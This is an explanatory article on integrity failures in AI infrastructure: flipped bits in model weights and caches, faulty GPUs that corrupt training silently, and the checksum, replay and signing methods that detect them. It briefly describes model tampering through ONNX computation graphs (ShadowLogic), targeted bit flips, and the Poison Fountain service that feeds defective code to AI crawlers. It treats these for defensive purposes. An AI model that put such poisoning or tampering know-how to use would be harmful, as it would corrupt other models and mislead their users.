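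Kumaresan added a check for NaN and infinite values after loading. The check takes little compute and is worth having, but it can't detect finite garbage values, such as those in the matrix above. Kumaresan's program also replaces NaN values in the gradients with zeros before writing, which keeps training stable but could hide evidence of a fault.

*Why Atomicity Matters to AI/ML Infrastructure* (2026) proposes a better test, which records the model's loss on a held-out batch of text when the checkpoint is saved. After loading, the program runs the same batch and rejects the checkpoint if the loss differs by more than a set threshold. Some difference is normal on other hardware because of rounding. The test would expose a scrambled matrix or stale weights, but it can miss small errors that change the loss by less than the threshold, so it works best alongside a hash of each tensor in memory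 after loading.

### One flipped bit

The effect of a flipped bit depends mostly on its position. A bfloat16 number with sign bit *s*, exponent *e* and fraction *m* has the value

(−1)^*s* × 2^(*e* − 127) × (1 + *m*/128)

The closest bfloat16 number to 0.01 has *s* = 0, *e* = 120 and *m* = 36, which gives about 0.01001. In binary, the exponent is 01111000 and the fraction is 0100100. One flip can change the weight as follows:

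| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.01001 |
| Highest exponent bit | 3.4 × 10³⁶ |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 5.4 × 10⁻²² |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.02002 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.01392 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.01007 |

*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that flipping exponent bit *p*, counted from zero at the low end, multiplies or divides the value by 2 to the power 2^*p*. For the highest bit, that is a factor of 2¹²⁸. Any weight between −2 and 2 has a 0 in that bit, so flipping it makes almost any weight enormous.

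An enormous weight is usually obvious at once. The largest bfloat16 number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so multiplying the corrupted weight by an input of just over 100 gives infinity, and the model soon produces NaN or nonsense. One exception is a weight used only for a rare token, which does no harm until that token appears.

A flip in the lowest fraction bit changes the weight by 0.6%, slightly more than the rounding error of up to 0.4% that bfloat16 already introduces. The model might occasionally choose a different word, but nobody would know which word the undamaged model would have chosen. A search for extreme values detects a flip that produces one, but detecting a change this small requires a hash.

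### How many random flips a model tolerates

Most single bit flips do little harm. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one random bit at a time in three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Flips in the weights lowered average accuracy by at most 1.9 percentage points on multiple-choice tests. The largest drop was on a coding test, from 42.4% to 37.4%. These averages may hide rare but severe failures. The coding score would have fallen by about the same amount if one flip in eight had ruined every answer and the others had done nothing.

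The main tests used float16. In further tests, bfloat16 was the most fragile format, as expected from its wider exponent. Flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies a float16 number by at most 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

Ko and colleagues measured how often a flip in the highest exponent bit breaks a model. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, an average of 1.5 such flips per trial reduced accuracy to near random guessing in 10 of 100 trials, and an average of 0.15 flips did so in 1 of 100. Both results imply that each flip had about a 7% chance of breaking the model. This figure is only a rough guide to damage in a stored file, because more than 99% of the flips would have hit activations, the temporary values a model computes as it runs. Flips in the sign and fraction bits had little effect until about 1 in 100,000 of those bits was wrong.

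Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped bits only in stored weights. At low error rates, the models still wrote fluent text but reasoned badly. On mathematics problems, higher rates led to mixed languages and unfinished answers, then to meaningless tokens. On coding problems, the output abruptly became meaningless tokens once more than about one bit in a billion was wrong, which is around 110 flips in a 7-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights. At the lowest rate they tested, most trials would have had no flips, so some of the bad reasoning at that rate was probably the models' ordinary mistakes.

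Models with integer weights can tolerate far more errors, because an integer has no exponent, so a flip can't push it outside its normal range. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports tests that flipped 3 in every 10,000 bits, or roughly 200,000 in total, in OPT-125M, a small model with 8-bit weights. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, stayed near normal in most trials but rose above 100 in 26 of 500. The researchers examined some of these failures and found flips that could cause severe damage on their own.

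### Which weights matter most

Wen and colleagues found that the attention and MLP layers, which do most of a language model's computation, were the most sensitive to bit flips, and the embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers, were the least sensitive. Huang and colleagues traced computation faults within the last block of layers and found that the most fragile part was the down-projection, which compresses a long list of intermediate values into a shorter one.

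Losing a few individual weights can make a model collapse. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed weights that earlier research had identified as critical, and all five models they tested this way collapsed. The perplexity of OLMo-7B rose from 9.6 to 42,024. In five other models, removing weights chosen by size alone had no measurable effect, so size alone is not enough to identify the critical weights.

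Flipping a weight's second-highest exponent bit has almost the same effect as setting the weight to zero, and a search for extreme values would miss it. A random flip is very unlikely to hit one of a handful of critical weights among billions. But an attacker who can choose which bits to flip doesn't depend on chance, so tests that flip random bits are little help in predicting deliberate damage.

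OLMo-7B still scored 60.5% on a four-choice test after its collapse, down from 73.3%. A multiple-choice score can look tolerable even when the model can no longer predict text, so a test after loading should measure loss or perplexity.

### What a signature adds

Anyone who can replace the weights on a download page may also be able to replace the manifest beside them, so publishers should sign the manifest. They should keep the secret key elsewhere and tell users whose signature to expect.

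The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025 and introduced a specification that June. The software hashes every file in a model's directory, signs the list of names and hashes, and stores the result in a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the weights. Publishers can sign with their own key or certificate, or use Sigstore, a service that issues a short-lived certificate to a verified identity, such as an email address, and records the signature in a public log. The user's program checks the signature and the signer's identity, then hashes the files again. By default, it rejects the model if a file has changed, disappeared or been added.

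NVIDIA, an early adopter, began signing the models in its NGC catalogue in March 2025. Signatures help only users whose software checks them, and most download scripts for the older face datasets did not check the hashes supplied with the data.

A valid signature also doesn't prove that the publisher signed the right model. If EleutherAI had signed its mislabelled Pythia checkpoints, every signature would have been valid. An old release keeps its valid signature too, so a download site could serve last year's faulty version as the current one. The signed files should therefore include a version number, which the user's program compares with the version it requested.

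### Files other than the weights

A manifest that covers only the weights leaves out several files that affect the model's output. The configuration file contains settings that the loading program can't infer from the tensors. One is the base value for encoding the positions of words, which is 10,000 in Llama 2 and 500,000 in Llama 3. A wrong value doesn't change the shape of any tensor, so the model still loads normally, but it handles text badly.

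A wrong tokenizer turns the model's input into the wrong numbers, as it does with training data. A damaged chat template, the file that marks where the user's message and the model's reply begin, can also make an undamaged model respond strangely. These files are all small, so hashing them takes almost no time.

Some formats, such as ONNX, also store the computation graph, the list of operations that the model performs. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) showed that someone can change a model's behaviour through the graph without changing the weights, so they recommend hashing or signing the whole graph. Changes to the graph can also alter a model's behaviour by accident. They cite a study of ONNX's optimizer, a tool that rewrites graphs to run faster, in which nearly 30% of classification models gave different accuracy afterwards. A publisher should therefore test the optimized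 model before signing it.

### Weights and cached data in a running server

Once a server has loaded a model, the weights may stay in GPU memory for weeks. Ko and colleagues describe the usual protection, an error-correcting code (ECC) that adds 16 check bits to every 256 bits of data. It corrects any single flipped bit and detects any two, as well as about 99.6% of larger errors. In 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, Meta had 72 interruptions from memory errors that ECC couldn't correct, about one every 18 hours.

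Many GPUs with GDDR memory, a cheaper type, come with ECC disabled, according to *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026). Operators should turn ECC on and record the errors it reports. Even then, ECC doesn't detect when a software bug overwrites a weight, because the memory stores the wrong value with matching check bits.

Periodic hashing can detect weights that become corrupted in GPU memory after loading. This method is inferred from scrubbing in storage systems, which regularly reread stored data to check for errors. The weights don't change while a server is answering requests, so the server can hash them just after a verified load and again every hour, then compare the results. A GPU that reads 3 TB a second can read 80 GB of weights in about 0.03 seconds. A simple checksum computed on the GPU is enough to detect accidental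 errors, but the server should copy the expected values to another machine.

*LM-Fix* (2025) describes a detector for bit flips in a running model's weights that needs less than 1 KB of extra memory. It missed a very small fraction of single-bit flips, mostly in the lowest bits, and the missed flips had no meaningful effect on perplexity. Missing them may be acceptable for a chatbot, but not for an operator who must prove that a server is running the exact published weights.

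Servers also keep temporary data that no published manifest can cover. When many requests begin with the same instructions, the server processes that text once and stores the intermediate results in a key-value cache for later requests. A flipped bit in a shared cache block can affect every request that uses that block.

Yamamoto and Matsuura tested this in vLLM, a popular program for running language models, with 2,400 single-bit flips in cached data. For 13 of the 16 bit positions, the output almost always remained coherent but often changed, as when "Helium" became "Oxygen" in one answer. Even flips in the lowest fraction bit changed at least one response in 64% of trials. Flips in the highest exponent bit produced gibberish in 127 of 150 trials. The damage didn't fade over the next 100 requests, because the server kept using the same block.

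The researchers then added a check that computes a SHA-256 hash of each shared block when vLLM stores it and compares that hash with a new one every time a request uses the block. If the hashes differ, vLLM discards the block and recomputes it. The check detected all 120 flips in a test and raised no false alarms. Average speed was 13.80 tokens per second with the check and 13.69 without it, which the researchers attribute to measurement noise. A bit can still flip after the check but before the GPU reads the block.

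The overhead would probably be higher on a busy server. Yamamoto and Matsuura ran one request at a time on a machine whose processor and GPU share memory, and they call their result a lower bound. Each block held 16 tokens and took 2.25 MiB, so the six shared blocks came to about 14 MB. At 1 GB/s, hashing them takes 14 milliseconds, which is hard to notice in a response that takes several seconds. A shared prompt of 10,000 tokens would fill 625 blocks, or about 1.5 GB, and hashing them for every request would take about 1.5 seconds on one processor core. For prompts that long, a server could use a faster hash on the GPU or check each block every few seconds instead of at every request.

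## Errors made by the processor before any checksum exists

A hash of a model's weights can reveal only changes made after the hash was computed, so it can't reveal a mistake in the arithmetic that produced the weights. Suppose a weight is 0.500, the learning rate is 0.01, and the correct gradient (the number the program uses to adjust the weight) is 0.2. The new weight should be 0.500 − 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.498. If a faulty chip gets the gradient's sign wrong, the program stores 0.502 instead. The program then hashes the checkpoint with the wrong weight already in it, so every later check passes.

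The parity inconsistencies in the NetApp study are a similar problem. A miscalculated parity block can have a valid checksum, but a scrub can find the error by recomputing the parity from the data blocks, which are still on the disks. A new weight is computed from the old weights, the optimizer state and a batch of text, but the training program soon overwrites the first two. To detect an error in a new weight, developers must check the arithmetic as it happens or keep the inputs and compute the step again. The comparison with parity is an inference, but AI developers already use both methods.

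### How often chips compute wrongly

In 2021, Dixit and colleagues at Facebook (now Meta) reported on silent errors, and Hochschild and colleagues at Google traced such errors to manufacturing defects in processor cores. Both companies found higher error rates than software engineers expect, according to Khosla's *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026).

Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) later published more detailed figures from Google in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*. They estimate that about one in every 1,000 chips in Google's data centres causes silent errors, whatever the type of chip. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips would contain about ten such chips. The median defective AI accelerator produced about one wrong output every 45 days of checked training (916,000 per billion hours). On one widely used server platform, tests before deployment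 found only 12% of the defective machines.

Two ByteDance studies published in July 2026 give the most detailed account of such faults in AI training. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 defective GPUs from the company's clusters and introduces SDCHunter, a system that finds the faulty GPU after a training run behaves abnormally. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces AEGIS, which checks calculations continuously during training. During 35 million GPU-hours, AEGIS detected 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs and slowed training by 0.86%.

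That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, so a job on 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days. Other companies' figures are similar. Google estimated one every week or two while training its Gemini models, and Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent errors. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Meta counted only errors that stopped the run, whereas just three of the 18 incidents in the AEGIS study caused a visible training failure.

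Faults can also develop after a GPU enters service. In Zheng and colleagues' study, 25% appeared in tests before deployment, another 25% within two months, 10% within six months and 40% at around one year. Once a GPU began to make errors, its error rate usually rose. Zheng and colleagues blame ageing, citing the vendor's analysis that heavy use gradually changes circuit resistance. Mitra and colleagues also found chips that fail after deployment, but much earlier than ordinary wear would explain, and attribute these failures to manufacturing defects that get worse in use. The two explanations may overlap, since a year is early in a chip's expected life. Testing each GPU once on arrival is therefore not enough. At ByteDance, removing faulty GPUs seems to have helped, as AEGIS detected 13 incidents in the first half of its deployment and five in the second.

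### Why stress tests miss faulty GPUs

Operators usually look for bad GPUs with a stress test, which runs standard calculations and checks for failures or wrong answers. Zheng and colleagues tried several stress tests on GPUs they had confirmed as defective. GPU-Burn, a popular free tool, detected 20% of them, and standard hardware diagnostics detected 30%. The best of the tests, which searches for inputs likely to expose errors, detected 37.5%.

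Many faults depend on the numbers involved. Zheng and colleagues ran matrix multiplications on three defective GPUs, using input values of different sizes. In 32-bit arithmetic, two of the GPUs made errors throughout the tested range. The third made errors only for certain bands of values, and those errors were tiny, at less than 0.001.

Whether a fault causes errors also depends on which part of the chip does the calculation and in what number format. Zheng and colleagues tested four GPUs that had failed at matrix multiplication. All four gave correct results in bfloat16 and float16, the formats most common in AI training, but made errors in other formats. By contrast, Lei and colleagues found a GPU with a matrix unit that gave wrong answers for bfloat16 inputs, although the ordinary arithmetic circuits beside it handled the same inputs correctly. A test has to use the right circuit, format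 and values to expose such a fault.

Even then, the fault may not appear every time. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times on one faulty GPU with identical settings, and only one run went wrong. Across the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied, the share of replays that produced an error ranged from 100% down to one in 100 million.

When Zheng and colleagues added code to record intermediate results, the error rate fell on two GPUs, probably because the extra work changed the timing. Temperatures, clock speeds and hardware error counters looked normal on the defective GPUs.

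Lei and colleagues also ran the vendor's diagnostics on eight machines that had previously made silent errors. The tests took hours and detected two. An earlier ByteDance study had reported a detection rate of about 70%, but these eight machines were unusually hard cases because they had passed strict tests before joining the cluster. Another GPU failed a diagnostic, passed every test after a reboot and developed the same fault a month later. Passing tests after a reboot is therefore a poor reason to put a suspect GPU back into service.

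### Whether memory is also to blame

The two ByteDance studies have conflicting findings about memory. Zheng and colleagues state that memory is not a source of silent errors in their cases because ECC protects it in both processors and GPUs. They also found no relation between ECC error counts and wrong results.

Lei and colleagues report a counterexample. A training program saved a 32-bit number in GPU memory during the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions. When the program read the number again during the backward pass, which computes the gradients, one bit had changed. ECC should have corrected this, but it reported no error. Lei and colleagues attribute the change to a fault in the GPU's memory and suspect that its ECC had failed.

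The counterexample carries more weight, because normal ECC counts are no evidence against a fault that ECC doesn't count. Memory was at fault in only one of the eight machines, and the others had calculation faults, but a count of zero ECC errors still doesn't prove that the numbers in memory are right.

### What the loss curve hides

A faulty chip can make a model's training loss jump suddenly, and developers who see such a jump often suspect bad data or a software bug. Zheng and colleagues describe a case in which engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint. The loss spiked in six of them, at different steps, while others went smoothly. A software bug would normally appear at the same point each time, so the engineers began to suspect the hardware. In other cases, a wrong count or index crashed the program several operations later, and the error message pointed to a line of code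 that was correct.

Most computation errors are less obvious. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service because they made silent errors. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both, using software that gave bit-identical results on all healthy machines. Over 2,500 steps, the loss curves were almost identical, but the weights on the faulty machines drifted from the correct ones. One machine made no errors for the first 450 steps, and then its weights began to drift quickly.

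The errors were fairly small. When Ma and colleagues reset the weights to the correct values after every step, the error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size. Without the reset, the weights on most of the faulty machines drifted from the correct values at similar rates, even though some machines made far more errors than others. This suggests that even a small error can put training on a different path, and that ordinary training then moves the weights further from the correct values.

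Training that diverges from a healthy machine's doesn't necessarily produce a worse model. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On most faulty machines, the resulting model scored about as well as one trained on a healthy machine, and its answers changed no more than they did when the training data was reordered. The exception was a run in which the loss spiked near the end of training, producing a model that scored zero on a test where the one trained on a healthy machine scored 90.8%. In other runs, the loss spiked earlier and the model had time to recover.

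Small drift may not matter to a developer who only wants a capable model, but it matters to someone who must show that a checkpoint came from the recorded data and code, because a correct machine would have produced different weights.

Zheng and colleagues tested how much a model's tensors can be corrupted without a clear change in the loss. They changed 10% of the tensor values by 1% in one run and by 10% in another. The loss initially differed from that of a normal run by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training continued. On defective GPUs, the first wrong tensor appeared well before any change in the loss, so a checkpoint saved before a loss spike may already be damaged.

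Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, deliberately flipped bits in the inputs to a GPU's matrix-multiply instructions. The errors changed the weights wherever in the model they occurred, but only flips in the exponent measurably raised the loss. Flips in the backward pass did the most harm because they damage the gradients directly.

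One of these faults defeats a common safety measure. Training programs usually limit the gradient's overall size, *G*, to some maximum τ by multiplying any larger gradient by τ/*G*. If a fault makes *G* infinite, this factor is zero and the program discards the whole gradient. The optimizer then updates the weights using only what it has stored from earlier steps. In a large cluster, one faulty chip could waste a step's work by thousands of others.

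The size of a loss spike is also a poor guide to lasting harm. The *TrainSDC* experiments injected faults into different parts of two small language models. Faults in the queries and keys, the numbers a model compares to decide which earlier tokens matter, barely changed the loss at first but led to the largest difference by the end of training. Faults in several other parts caused bigger jumps that mostly faded. These tests were extreme, with 100,000 corrupted values in each affected step. But in tests with only ten corrupted values on a 1-billion-parameter model, detectors for loss spikes and NaN values still left the final loss as far from normal as it was with no protection.

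Altenbernd and colleagues propose monitoring the size of the weight updates instead, and repeating a training step when that size suddenly jumps. In their tests on a 60-million-parameter model, injected faults raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61, and the method brought it back to 3.50 while slowing training by about 1%. However, they turned the faults off during each repeat, whereas a real defective chip may keep producing them. *TrainSDC* reports worse results for the same method, which slowed training by 11 to 12% and removed less than half of the lasting damage from sparse faults.

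### Checking a matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication takes up much of the time in AI training, and a checksum can verify it without repeating the whole calculation. For two matrices A and B, let **1** be a column of ones, so that multiplying a matrix by **1** adds up each of its rows. The method relies on the identity

(AB)**1** = A(B**1**)

The left side multiplies the matrices and then adds up the rows of the result. The right side adds up the rows of B first and multiplies A by those sums, which takes far less work. Here is an example:

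```
A = 1 2     B = 5 6     AB = 19 22     row sums: 41
    3 4         7 8          43 50               93
```

The rows of B add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying A by these sums gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93, which match the row sums of AB. If a faulty chip returns 54 instead of 50, the second row adds up to 97 instead of 93. The same check on columns should give 62 and 72, but the second column now adds up to 76. Both sums are 4 too high, so the error must be where the second row and second column meet, and the correct value is 54 − 4 = 50.

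Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the row check takes about 17 million plus some additions. The row check misses errors that cancel out within a row, such as one entry that is too high by 4 and another that is too low by 4.

Rounding causes more trouble because it can trigger false alarms. Suppose the two correct entries in a row are 257 and 261, which add up to 518. bfloat16 can hold only even numbers in this range, so a working GPU stores 256 and 260, which add up to 516, and the check reports a difference of 2. A tolerance of 2 would stop the false alarm but would also hide real errors of that size.

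The usual formula for the tolerance multiplies the number of products in each sum by the relative precision of the number format, and is valid only if the result is at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 products, Ma and colleagues calculate about 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic but about 32 in bfloat16. When they used the formula in bfloat16 anyway, they got false alarms on healthy machines.

AEGIS avoids most of this rounding by adding up the rows earlier. Modern GPUs multiply bfloat16 numbers but keep the running totals in 32-bit precision, and round them to bfloat16 only when they store the result. AEGIS computes its checksum from the 32-bit totals, so in the example above it adds 257 and 261 and gets the correct 518. In tests with injected faults, errors had to be roughly 10,000 times larger for checksums of the rounded results to detect them comparably well. In production, the 32-bit version detected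 every fault that AEGIS confirmed with a checksum. The check can't detect a mistake in the final rounding, which happens afterward.

Some differences remain even in 32-bit precision, so AEGIS sets its tolerance from the differences it has recently measured. When a difference exceeds the tolerance, AEGIS saves the suspicious row and the inputs needed to recompute it. It repeats the calculation while the GPU would otherwise be waiting for other GPUs, and reports a fault only if the two results differ.

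Khosla kept the rounded bfloat16 results and looked for a better tolerance, using about 80 million row checks on a healthy GPU to estimate the value that would give one false alarm per million multiplications. With that tolerance, the check caught 304 of 400 single flips in exponent bits, or 76%, but none of 600 samples with flips in the lowest fraction bits. Khosla had set a target of 90% for exponent bits in advance and reports the result as a failure. The experiment flipped bits in finished results, so it measures how well the check detects flips, not how often real GPUs fail.

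Matrix checksums may also miss errors that occur in operations they don't cover. When Ma and colleagues used them in 32-bit training on their 15 faulty machines, the checksums raised frequent alarms on only one. The errors may have been too small, the extra work may have made them rarer, or they may have occurred in other operations. Zheng and colleagues' data supports the last explanation, since the first error appeared in ordinary matrix multiplication on only about 17% of their defective GPUs.

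Lei and colleagues found a similar shortcut for attention, the part of a model that combines information from different tokens. Attention assigns weights to tokens, and each row of the weight matrix P adds up to 1. In the backward pass, the GPU computes one gradient, dV, from another, dO, with the formula dV = PᵀdO, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. Adding up the columns gives

**1**ᵀdV = (P**1**)ᵀdO = **1**ᵀdO

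The column sums of the two gradients must therefore match. If an earlier error has left P with rows that no longer add up to 1, the sums will usually differ, so this one comparison checks several calculations.

### Doing the same calculation twice

Checksums rely on algebraic properties that many operations lack, but any calculation can be checked by repeating it. To save memory, many training programs already discard intermediate results after the forward pass and recompute them in the backward pass. AEGIS uses exclusive-or to combine all the bits of each result into a short fingerprint, then compares the fingerprints from the two passes. This method found 12 of the 18 incidents, and checksums and related warnings found the other six. One alarm came from a software bug that had overwritten memory, so a mismatch doesn't always mean faulty hardware.

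*TrainSDC* found the most lasting damage in the computation of queries and keys. Its system therefore computes all of them twice and compares fingerprints of the results, but uses checks that need less computation elsewhere in the forward pass.

For the backward pass, the system makes flipped bits less harmful instead of trying to detect them. It multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵, which scales every gradient by the same factor, then divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ before the update. For example, bfloat16 stores a gradient of 2⁻²⁰ with the exponent code 107, or 01101011 in binary. Flipping the fourth bit from the left changes a 0 to a 1 and makes the gradient 65,536 times larger. After scaling, the exponent code is 122, or 01111010. The same flip now changes a 1 to a 0 and makes the gradient 65,536 times smaller, which does much less damage to the update.

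Repeating a calculation on the same GPU doesn't reveal an error if the GPU makes the same mistake both times, because the results match. The *TrainSDC* experiments assume that errors are momentary, but every incident in the AEGIS study came from a lasting hardware fault. Lei and colleagues report that the errors themselves varied from run to run, which is why repeats could reveal them. That finding may partly reflect the method, because repeats on one GPU can't expose an error that never varies. Some of Zheng and colleagues' GPUs produced errors in every replay. Finding such a GPU requires a known correct answer or a comparison with another GPU.

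### Deterministic replay

Deterministic replay repeats a whole stretch of training under conditions that should give bit-identical results on healthy hardware. As with the replay of a single step, the developers need the full saved state, including that of the random number generators, and the same data and code. They also have to control several sources of variation:

- The GPU software must use the same version of each operation, so the developers turn off features that pick the fastest one at run time.
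- Operations in which many threads add to the same number must do so in a fixed order, because rounding depends on the order.
- The network software must combine gradients in a fixed order, even if a failed connection would normally make it choose another route.

The number of GPUs also affects the loss. Zheng and colleagues found that the loss differed more between healthy runs on 64 and 128 GPUs than between runs on 64 GPUs with and without a defective one. Replaying a run on fewer GPUs is therefore useful only if the software keeps the calculations in the same order. Fixing the order required the team to rewrite some operations, but it changed the time per training step by less than 0.01% and reduced debugging time by 70%.

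SDCHunter uses replay to find a bad GPU as follows:

1. After a loss spike, a NaN value or an unexplained crash, it returns to the latest checkpoint and divides the GPUs into two halves, each with complete copies of the model.
2. Both halves train on the same batches. SDCHunter hashes the results that pass from one stage of the model to the next and compares the hashes.
3. If the hashes differ and it isn't clear which side is wrong, a third set of healthy machines repeats the work. The two sets that agree reveal the faulty group.
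4. The operators remove that group and resume training, usually within an hour of isolating it.
5. Away from the main job, SDCHunter replays the problem step on the suspect group and on a healthy one, and hashes every intermediate tensor. The first mismatch identifies the GPU and the operation.

This order saves time because hashing only the results that GPUs send one another slows a replay by about 4%, while hashing the output of every operation makes it almost eight times slower.

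SDCHunter's main limitation is that it starts only after something looks wrong. Fifteen of the 18 incidents in the AEGIS study caused no visible failure, so they would probably never have triggered it. A replay without errors also doesn't prove that a GPU is sound. If a fault shows up in 1% of replays, a 99% chance of seeing it requires about 460 replays, by the same formula as for random samples of stored files.

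### Hashing copies of the same model

Large training runs often have a second copy of the weights to compare against. In data-parallel training, several groups of GPUs each hold a full copy of the model and process different batches. They average their gradients and make the same update, so all the copies should be bit-for-bit identical. The library that Poolside uses for its coding models spreads one full copy of the model and optimizer across a group of GPUs and can replicate it on other groups.

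At a chosen step, each group hashes its weights and optimizer state, and a program compares the hashes. Altenbernd and colleagues report that Elsen and colleagues recommended this check in 2023. The comparison can detect a memory error in one copy, a mistake in one group's update or a message that never arrived. With two copies, a mismatch doesn't show which is wrong, but with three or more, the copy that differs from the rest is probably wrong.

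However, the check misses the kind of error described at the start of this section. Suppose group 1 should compute a gradient of 0.2 but gets 8.2, while group 2 correctly computes 0.4. The average should be 0.3, but both groups receive 4.3 and make the same wrong update. Their weights remain identical, so the hashes match.

To detect this error, a program must compare gradients before the groups average them. Ma and colleagues suggest adding a group that repeats the work of a different regular group at each step, so that the two gradients can be compared. With 64 regular groups, this adds about 1.6% to the computation and checks each group once every 64 steps. It would miss most one-off errors but would soon find a GPU that often makes errors. Google similarly used spare machines to scan for silent errors for Gemini.

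### Cost and coverage

| Method | Cost | Measured coverage | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the loss or gradient size | Almost none | 25% of defective GPUs and 16–17% of injected faults (Zheng and colleagues) | Small errors that build up |
| Hardware diagnostics | Hours offline | 30% of defective GPUs (Zheng and colleagues); 2 of 8 machines (Lei and colleagues) | Faults that need particular inputs |
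| Watching the size of updates | About 1% (Altenbernd and colleagues) or 11–12% (*TrainSDC*) | Restored normal loss in one study but not the other | Errors that barely change the update |
| AEGIS | 0.86% in production, up to 2.6% with full checks | 18 incidents; 8 of 8 machines in a later test | Unprotected operations; errors that repeat exactly |
| SDCHunter | Less than 4% during a replay | All confirmed defective GPUs; 91% of injected faults | Starts only after a visible problem |
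| Hashing copies of the weights | One pass over the weights per check | No published figure | Wrong gradients that every copy receives |

The perfect scores in the table are limited evidence of coverage. Zheng and colleagues measured SDCHunter's coverage on defective GPUs that SDCHunter itself had found, so any GPU it had missed would not have been in the sample. AEGIS's eight machines were also known to be faulty before the test. AEGIS's production record is better evidence, because Lei and colleagues used other means to look for faults it had missed, and found one in an operation that AEGIS didn't check. The low overhead in production depends on checking only a sample of the matrix multiplications and attention calculations.

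Continuous checks like those in AEGIS can find errors that leave the loss unchanged, and a replay on other machines can then show which GPU is responsible. Both require deterministic training, so developers should set it up before starting a long run.

Training teams should also record which GPUs worked on each stretch of training and store that record with the checkpoints' lineage. This recommendation is an inference from how late many faults are found. If a GPU fails a test in June, the record would show which checkpoints since its last clean test may contain its errors, even though all their hashes still match.

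## Data that was already wrong when it was hashed

In the 1950s the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* printed its articles in columns. When somebody later digitised two of these articles, the software joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next, producing "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that doesn't exist.

The phrase appeared again in 2017 and 2019, in the English captions and abstracts of papers from Iran. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) attributes this to a translation error, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a real technique. According to Retraction Watch (2025), a Russian chemist writing under a pseudonym reported the phrase on an online forum in November 2022. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing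 it.

Snoswell and colleagues then gave language models snippets of the original articles to complete. GPT-3 consistently completed them with the nonsense phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers concluded, from what developers have disclosed about their training data, that the models most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl.

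Every stored copy of those articles may be intact. If the archive hashed its scans on the day it made them, the hashes still match, and scrubbing will never find a fault. Checksums, scrubs and copies can only show whether data has changed. Here the earliest digital version was already wrong, so someone would have to check the printed page to find the mistake.

### Why random damage shows up

A checksum works by making most patterns of bits invalid. The smallest example is two data bits followed by their exclusive-or:

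| | Patterns |
|---|---|
| Valid | 000, 011, 101, 110 |
| Invalid | 001, 010, 100, 111 |

Any two valid patterns differ in at least two places, so a single flipped bit always produces an invalid one. Two flips produce another valid pattern, so the check misses them. A code's distance is the smallest number of places in which two valid patterns differ. A code with distance *d* detects any combination of up to *d* − 1 flips.

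For heavier damage, what matters is how rare the valid patterns are. With *k* data bits and *r* check bits there are 2^(*k*+*r*) possible patterns, of which 2^*k* are valid, so the valid share is

2^*k* / 2^(*k*+*r*) = 2^(−*r*)

If damage scrambles a file at random, the chance that the result still matches an n-bit checksum is 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1 in 2 for the single parity bit above, 1 in 4.3 billion for CRC-32, and about 1 in 10⁷⁷ for SHA-256. The chance doesn't depend on the file's size, so a 32-byte hash can protect a terabyte as well as a page.

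English has some redundancy of its own. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that a character of printed English carries roughly one bit of information, while a random choice among 26 letters and a space carries 4.75. By that estimate, only about one in 2³⁷⁵ random strings of 100 characters would pass as English. This redundancy lets proofreaders spot errors such as "electrcn".

A sentence can follow every rule of spelling and grammar and still be false. "Water freezes at 0 °C" and "Water freezes at 9 °C" differ by one character, and both are correct English with valid hashes. Likewise, a photograph of a cancerous mole labeled "harmless" is as valid a record as one with the right label.

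Other documents can supply some of the missing redundancy because many of them state the same facts, but this helps only if they were written independently. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" may have reached all 22 papers that mention it from a few sources. The papers would then share an error, much as two drives with the same firmware bug can fail together.

### Filters that check form

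Dataset builders filter their text and code for quality. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether these filters detect false content. They collected the output of Poison Fountain, a service that gives AI companies' web crawlers text and code with deliberate mistakes. One program writes an empty value when there is data to save, and tries to save the data when there is none. Three annotators examined 164 of the code files and found at least one such defect in 66.5% of them.

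The researchers then ran Poison Fountain's code through the public filters for StarCoder2, a code model. The filters accepted 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Of the audited files that passed, 65.2% were defective, so the filters had removed almost none of the errors.

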